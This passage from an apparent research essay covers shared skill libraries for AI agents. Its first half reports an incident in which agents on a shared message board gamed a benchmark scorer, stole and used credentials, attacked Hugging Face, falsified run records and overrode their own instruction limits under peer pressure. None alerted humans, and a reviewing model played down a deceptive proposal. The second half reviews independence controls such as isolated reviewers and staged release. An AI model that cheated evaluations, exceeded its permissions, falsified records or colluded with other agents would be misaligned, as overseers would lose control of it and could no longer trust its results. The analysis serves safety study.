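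| July 10 | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them. |
| July 11 | Hundreds of agents joined the attack. |
| July 12 | Many agents stopped running at the same moment, for unknown reasons. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locked out those that remained. |

The agents found a general way to cheat in less than four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

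Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in, some only briefly. These agents were not typical of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, most of which never used the board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that agents were more likely to use it when their tasks were hard and they had more room to reason. Many were therefore stuck and already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board.

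### A mistaken belief about the scorer

Once the agents could produce the right answer to any task, they could have submitted it and received full marks. They kept working because they believed the scorer would also check the record of each run and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way.

The agents had good reason to think that only the intended flaw would count. *ExploitGym* counts an attempt as successful only if the answer is right and a second model, after reading the full record, agrees that the agent used the intended flaw. Some agents had read the paper online, and the task instructions also warned that other approaches would fail. But OpenAI's version of the benchmark left out the second check, so the agents were following a rule that applied only to the published version, much like a lesson that is missing the condition under which it holds.

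Because of this mistake, most activity on the board from the evening of July 9 until the attack began went into trying to persuade the imagined scorer that improperly obtained answers were legitimate. The attack grew out of the same effort. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Many also hoped to find solutions. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely, but OpenAI likewise concluded that agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of a check that did not exist.

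The belief also discouraged agents from submitting an answer they had seen, which was the simplest way to test it. Agents described themselves as "poisoned" once they had seen the answer to their task, because they expected the scorer to notice, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. An agent that submitted an answer then stopped running, so it could not report its score. A few agents arranged to send back information about the scorer after they had submitted, but the investigators found no sign that the others learned the truth this way.

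The agents were better at correcting mistakes about things they could observe. Their virtual computers sometimes reset without warning, and an early theory was that they were short of memory. That theory lost support as agents reported resets with plenty of memory free. Another agent predicted when the next resets would come, and others rejected its theory when the prediction failed. The correction was imperfect, because some agents later rushed their plans after believing another false prediction. Still, the contrast suggests that a shared store is most likely to preserve an error when its users can't see the results of acting on it.

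As in an information cascade, each new agent that acted on the belief about the scorer added no evidence for it. But the belief might have become common without the board, because every agent had the warning in its own instructions. The clearest sign of the board's influence is a handover in which the agent that started the board told its successor that the known answers were unusable because the scorer was strict. The successor then organized hundreds of agents to get around the problem.

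### Same aim, different jobs

The successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

During the attack, some agents looked for credentials, some looked for weaknesses and others coordinated. They named owners for shared projects and developed conventions for asking others to wait or vetoing a plan. These conventions did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.

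Agents that share a library may therefore share a mistaken aim but act differently. Comparing each agent with its peers might have revealed little, because an agent searching for credentials would look different from one assigning work. Measuring only actions would also underestimate homogenization. Researchers studying a shared library would need to examine the agents' goals as well as their actions.

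The division of labor also made the shared mistake more harmful. If 1,000 agents load a skill with a wrong formula, they produce 1,000 separate wrong spreadsheets. In this case, however, the agents built on each other's work and reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have.

Some of this progress depended on agents risking their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then agreed because it thought its chance of a good score was already close to zero, so it had little to lose. It was wrong, because the real scorer would have accepted its existing answer.

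### Copying and reinvention

Wijk and colleagues matched nearly all of the messages to the agents that wrote them, so they could trace how some ideas spread. One harmless idea was the mailbox, a separate place on the board for messages to one agent. The first appeared on July 9, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own because the main list had become too long. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox and decided to adopt the convention.

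A method of falsifying records spread too. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators had, contained falsified entries, though all the entries they found were small tests. At least three agents seem to have falsified records before the agent whose method spread. One stopped running seconds after it succeeded, and the other two don't appear to have posted a ready-to-use version with instructions, which the later agent did. The investigators may have reconstructed the times wrongly, and they aren't sure that this explains why only the later agent's method spread. If it does, a strategy's spread depends partly on how easy its author makes it to reuse, and skills are meant to make strategies easy to reuse.

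The repeated inventions make it harder to judge how much the board contributed, because agents on the same base model may come up with the same idea without reading about it there.

### Agents that objected

A few agents stayed out, including one that noticed another agent's malicious uploads to Hugging Face and decided to avoid the whole activity. OpenAI quotes others that called the attack unethical and declined to take part. It also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

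More often, agents objected to a particular tactic. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so it was apparently willing to help with the attack but not to deceive a person.

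Neither account gives the number of agents that refused, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Other agents could also persuade an agent to set aside its doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not permit it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

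The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some thought it was not their task or saw no way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board, where the agents they were worried about could read them. The people responsible for the evaluation were not looking there.

### The model or the message board?

About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the effects of sharing a model can't be separated from the effects of sharing a board. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and later found that training had also rewarded some cheating and unauthorized communication. Agents trained this way might have behaved similarly without a board.

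Agents had been leaving each other messages on a board during training since May. OpenAI erased that board in early July when it rebuilt the service, without realizing how important the messages were. Evaluations restarted on July 7, and by the next day agents were communicating again. Deleting the messages could not remove what the model had already learned while they existed. An administrator who deletes a bad lesson from a skill library faces a similar problem if a developer has already trained a model on runs that used it.

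GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, so the board reached agents on more than one model. Wijk and colleagues do not report how many agents on each model joined after reading it, which we would need to know to compare the models.

Better evidence for the store's own effect comes from July 19, after the study period. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. This is the part of the incident most like a skill library, since the written material was enough to carry a strategy from one model's agents to another's without any need for messages between them. It is only one case, and the later agents might have regained access without the material.

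For the most part, though, the board was a live conversation. Agents could ask questions, bargain and pressure each other, whereas an agent that loads a skill can only read it. Any agent could also post without passing a test first. One agent confirmed that the general way to cheat produced the right answer, and several reproduced other agents' methods and shared their results. But these checks came after the methods had been posted, so the incident provides little evidence about how well a validation step would have worked. A curated library might spread fewer bad strategies, but agents might also question them less. Many of the agents in this case recognized that what they read on the board was outside their task.

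Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and ran no controlled comparison, such as repeating the evaluation with the board closed. They could not run the internal model. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could redact confidential details. Their agreement with OpenAI's account is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both accounts relied on OpenAI's records and OpenAI's report drew partly on their investigation.

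The investigators also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Its reviews often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the review did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another reviewing agent to look again, it suggested that the first review might have made the behavior sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the proposal.

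## Ways to share skills and keep checks independent

In the July case, one reviewing agent played down a malicious proposal partly because the agents under review had approved it. A company with a shared library can limit such influence by controlling when its agents share, what its reviewers read and how fast a new skill spreads. Each control reduces the benefit of sharing, and one aimed at the wrong cause can reduce it greatly without preventing anything.

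### Attempting the task before sharing

The simplest control is to have each agent finish its own attempt before it sees another agent's. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested this in *The Interaction Tax* on 11 optimization problems, such as packing circles and planning short routes between cities. They built some teams from a single model and others from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In several arrangements, agents read one another's complete solutions and then revised. In another, each agent proposed a solution alone and a final agent combined the proposals.

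The table shows how four arrangements changed the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same models working independently.

| Arrangement | One model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents revise a solution in turn | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One agent solves, one reviews, one revises | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Agents debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Agents propose alone, then one combines | +0.012 | +0.016 |

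Reading full solutions helped teams of agents running the same model, whose ideas were already similar, but hurt teams that mixed models. Agents tended to stay close to the first solution they saw, and the average distance between their solutions fell by 27%.

The two columns may differ partly because the mixed teams' independent solutions were better to begin with, which left less room for improvement. In a smaller test, the benefit of mixing models almost vanished when one problem was excluded, on which GPT-4o gave the same good answer every time. On average, no team arrangement beat all the single-agent methods. The three models are also well behind current ones.

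Reading each other's work did help when a fault was easy to point to. When teams had to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, a critic could name the items to remove. Mixed teams that debated produced a valid answer in all ten runs, while single-model teams did so in two. Faults were harder to spot when teams had to choose numbers so that no three were evenly spaced. On that problem, mixed teams produced no valid answers in ten runs, and single-model teams produced six.

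For a skill library, this suggests sharing the cause of a failure rather than a whole procedure. A note that a result is 100 times too small suggests a specific fix, and agents with different methods can all use it and keep those methods. Ann and colleagues suggest something similar, but they did not compare the kinds of information agents might exchange.

Agents that work alone first will probably fail more often at routine jobs, since agents without skills failed far more often on SkillsBench. Working alone first makes more sense for developing a new skill than for using a proven one.

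### Sharing within small groups

A company can also limit which agents share with each other. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated 100 agents looking for good solutions to a problem in which the value of one choice depended on other choices. Each agent copied a contact's solution if it was better, and otherwise tried a small change to its own.

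When all the agents were in contact with each other, a good solution spread at once and the group improved quickly. But soon all the agents held the same solution, and the search ended when no small change improved it. Groups that spread solutions slowly did worse at first but better in the end, because they had more time to find something different. Fast sharing doesn't have this drawback on a simple problem, where small improvements always lead to the best solution.

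People do not always follow this pattern. In Mason and Watts's *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), groups of 16 people did better when they were well connected, even on a problem that seemed to favor slow sharing. The participants may have copied each other less mechanically than the simulated agents did.

In *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with agents that learn by trial and error. The agents were small neural networks that trained on records shared by other agents. Ten agents combined elements to create new ones, earning more for those that were more advanced. In one task, two sequences of combinations each led to a moderate reward, but the best reward required stopping partway through both and combining the results.

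When all ten agents shared skills, no agent found the best solution in any run. When they worked in pairs and sometimes visited other pairs, at least one agent found it in 65% of runs. Groups that never shared did not differ significantly from either arrangement, so this task is better evidence against constant sharing than for occasional sharing. On a harder task with ten possible sequences, pairs with occasional visits beat every other arrangement, including no sharing. On a task with a single sequence, sharing brought no clear benefit.

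Larger groups did better when connections were limited but worse when every agent was connected to every other, which is discouraging for a library that serves 1,000 agents. On the single-sequence task, Nisioti and colleagues also found that full sharing gave each agent the most varied records but left the group with the least varied records overall. An administrator who looked at one agent's memory could therefore overestimate how varied the fleet's records are.

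A company could imitate the visiting pairs by giving each team its own library and letting teams occasionally exchange skills. The libraries would be less independent than they seem if a single agent wrote them all, as in FederatedSkill, or if every team installed the same popular public skill.

### Learning from the best skill without copying it

Most libraries promote whichever skill scores best. *AgentPSO* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents gain from moving toward the group's best skill. Four agents on GPT-5.4-mini began with different written instructions for solving math problems. After each batch, every agent saw the others' reasoning and which answers were right, then reflected on how to improve its own approach. It revised its instructions using this reflection, the best version it had written so far, and the best version in the group.

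A majority vote of the four agents was right on 79.5% of 200 test problems with all three guides, 76.0% with reflection alone, and 72.5% with the two best versions but no reflection. Agents that had kept their original instructions also scored 72.5%. The share of problems that at least one agent solved was 87.0% with all three guides and 80.5% without reflection.

The gap between 76.0% and 72.5% is only seven problems, so the order of the partial versions is uncertain. Still, the results show little sign that the agents gained from following the best text without working out why some attempts had succeeded. The choice of the best text was also unreliable, because each round of scoring used 20 problems and one lucky answer could change which text was chosen.

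The agents' instructions became more like the group's best version during training but remained clearly different. Agents with different instructions can still make the same errors, and variety has limited value if nobody can tell which agent is right. On difficult medical questions, at least one of these agents had the right answer more often than in a debating team (52.5% against 47.5%), but their majority vote was less accurate (36.0% against 43.5%).

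### Reviewers that do not load the skill

A company can also keep its reviewers from using the library, so that a skill that misleads an agent can't mislead its reviewer too. For shared skill libraries, this is only a proposal. The nearest evidence is Sion and April's finding that tests written in a fresh session caught more planted faults than tests written by the agent that wrote the code. Ann and colleagues had agents improve solutions using one scoring program, then scored the final solutions with a stricter program that the agents had never seen. The two programs gave different rankings on three of nine problems, so a library that tested skills only with the first program would sometimes have promoted the wrong skill.

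A reviewer without the library also lacks the correct instructions in it. If company policy is to report trade figures in thousands of dollars, a reviewer without knowing this may flag correct work as wrong. The company could give the reviewer a short, human-written description of a correct result and withhold the procedure. The reviewer could also do its own calculation first and read the skill only to explain a disagreement. Neither arrangement would remove the mistakes the reviewer makes because of its base model.

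### Comparison agents

A reviewer judges one piece of work at a time. To learn how the library affects agents' behavior in general, a company could have some agents repeat other agents' jobs without the library.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison with private notes. They let 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents explore separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours, then gave four new tasks to these agents and to 13 otherwise identical agents that had no notes.

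The notes usually helped. Agents with notes put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents without. But when the task was to build the tallest tower, two agents with notes managed only four blocks, fewer than any agent without notes. The researchers suspected that false beliefs were the cause. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this belief from its notes, it built significantly taller towers.

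In a fleet of 1,000 agents that each do one job a day, comparison agents could repeat 50 randomly chosen jobs. If all agents normally fail 1% of the time, the original and repeated answers would differ on about one job a day, rising to more than five after the faulty percentage skill arrived. A person would then have to work out which answers were right.

This would require 5% more agent work, plus the person's time. It would also keep other methods in use, so the company would still have evidence about them if the popular skill stopped working. The comparison is less informative when agents do much worse without skills, since most disagreements would then come from the comparison agents' mistakes. The comparison would also miss errors that the base model makes with or without the skill.

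### Records of who loaded what

A company can keep reviewers and comparison agents separate only if it knows what each agent has read. A list of installed skills is not enough, because agents ignore many of them and can pick up a skill's advice from a lesson that someone else's agent wrote. A useful record would list the exact version of every skill and lesson an agent loaded in each run, and the runs that produced each lesson.

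An administrator who discovered the missing multiplication by 100 could use such a record to find the affected spreadsheets and keep the corresponding runs out of future lessons. A system that discards its lessons, like Anti-Persistence, would leave less to trace, but the administrator would still need to know which stored runs were suspect.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt banks' methods for managing the risks of financial models, including an inventory of systems, a ranking by risk and records of provenance. They treat a bad update as a shock that hits the whole fleet. Dividing a fleet into segments limits how far trouble spreads from agent to agent, but it does little against a fault that every segment gets from the same source. If a company isolates ten groups of agents but updates them all from one library on the same night, a bad skill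 can still reach every group.

Records are much harder to keep across organizations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organization governs all the agents, several organizations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. One organization can impose a control on every agent only in the first setting. The report is mainly about agents that interact, but the same limits apply to agents that share a skill.

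Suppose a supplier's invoicing agent and a customer's invoice-checking agent have both installed a public skill that gets a tax rate wrong. Each company may keep perfect records of its own skills, but neither can see the other's, so the customer believes its check is independent. The companies could compare digital fingerprints of their installed skills. This would reveal exact copies without disclosing the skills' text, but it would miss edited copies.

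### Staged release and withdrawal

Suppose the faulty percentage skill goes to all 1,000 agents overnight, and someone discovers the fault after three days. The fleet normally has about 10 failures a day and now has about 100, so the skill causes roughly 270 extra failures. If the skill had gone first to 50 randomly chosen agents, those agents would have had about 15 failures in three days instead of one or two, and the other 950 would have been unaffected.

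Trials also delay good skills. If a good skill would prevent 90 failures a day, delaying it for a three-day trial would allow as many failures as the trial prevents with this bad skill. Most skills that pass a decent validation step are probably good, so giving every skill a long trial could do more harm than good. A shorter trial might be enough here, because five failures among 50 agents in one day would already be suspicious. Longer trials are easier to justify for work that is hard to correct, or when many failures at once would do extra damage.

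Small trials also miss rare flaws. If a flaw affects one job in 1,000, 50 agents will meet it about once in 20 days.

If a fault gets through, an administrator can withdraw the skill, provided the old version is still available, but a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible event, but the proof assumes that no review can stop the action in time. A company can sometimes make timely review possible by holding large payments overnight or having a person approve them.

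Companies may still invest too little in prevention. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyberattacks, they all do, because each company pays for its own prevention while others share the benefit. Staged release on a public marketplace could have the same problem, since early users bear the risk of testing a skill for everyone else.

### Varying the right thing

Variety helps only if it affects the step that makes agents fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage savings for many clients. Each agent uses a model from one of a few providers to predict which stocks will do well. Many agents also apply automatic rules to limit risk. One rule reduces the client's holdings when prices become volatile, and another halves them after a 15% loss.

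Kohli measured how far the agents' trading pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The table shows how several changes affected the size of these falls.

| Change | Effect on severe market falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% (no clear effect) |
| More personalized views | +3% to +6% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
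| Different settings for the risk rules | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

Varying the agents' views did not help, because agents that share a mistaken view mostly move money between stocks. They crowd into the same shares but sell others to buy them, so the market as a whole barely moves. The whole market falls when agents sell everything at once. Their risk rules make them do this because all the agents see the same volatility and reach the selling threshold together, whatever they think of particular stocks. If the rules have different settings, the agents sell on different days.

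A designer who finds the right step could still choose the wrong remedy. In the full simulation, different settings worked best for the volatility rule, reducing severe falls by 65%, while slower trading worked best for the loss rule, reducing them by 34%. A simplified version of the theory had suggested that slower trading would stabilize trading under the volatility rule but not under the loss rule.

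Using several providers did limit the damage from another kind of failure. When one provider gave its agents falsely pessimistic views for five days, the market fell 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents and 0.19% if it was one of ten providers with equal shares.

Kohli's simulation covers 20 large American companies and represents other investors only through a formula for how trades move prices, so nobody buys shares when they become cheap. More importantly, the agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, so changing providers cannot affect when a risk rule is triggered. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) argues that agents that interpret the market in the same way are likely to cross the same selling threshold at the same time. If a language model decides when to sell, mixing models might help more than it did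 in the simulation.

Using different models might make no difference. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, asked three language models what to do with a stock after a fake headline, and all three chose to sell everything. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decisions, one such headline caused a crash in every run, and the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started. Adding automatic halts and loss limits outside the model prevented the crash, because these restricted what the agents could do regardless of how they interpreted the headline.

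The same distinction matters for skills. As long as the purchasing agents follow a skill that switches them all to one backup supplier, having different opinions about suppliers won't help, but having different backups or waiting times would. Different waiting times won't help with the percentage skill, because a delay doesn't correct an error in a spreadsheet. The company needs to check those spreadsheets without using the skill.

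Kohli also partly addresses the problem of dependence that no single company can see. Companies could combine encrypted figures so that a supervisor learned only the total, with random noise added to protect individual clients. With 100,000 clients, the noise changed an estimate of the agents' independence by about 0.2%. Kohli's proposal concerns trades, but companies could probably count the agents that load a particular skill in the same way, since that number is also a total.

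### Errors that sharing can correct

Keeping agents apart also lets their individual mistakes persist. Twelve of the 13 agents on the island recorded how to jump while moving. The other never did, and it never got onto a raised platform during its 30 hours of exploration or the later tests. A note from any of the other 12 might have solved the problem.

Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents share their notes, because different agents had different false beliefs and some had none. They did not test this, and the result would depend heavily on how the agents combined the notes. Merging everything would have given all 13 agents the false advice about stacking, but if someone had compared the notes first, the contradiction between them would have been a reason to run a test. One agent had recorded that the island's rock could not be placed, then tried again from a different height and succeeded.

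Suppose each of 13 agents has a 10% chance of recording the same false belief. If their errors are independent, a majority will hold the belief only about once in 10,000 times. If the errors all come from the same tendency in their base model, all 13 agents will hold it 10% of the time, and pooling their records will make it look well supported. One agent on the island decided that a ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation had no aerodynamics. Other agents on the same model might have found that explanation just as convincing.

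Sharing also speeds up repairs, but only if they reach everyone at once. If a correction to the percentage skill were released in stages, the 950 agents outside the trial would keep making about 85 extra mistakes a day. But a hurried repair can introduce a new error, so it may be safer to restore the previous version for everyone and test the repair on a few agents.
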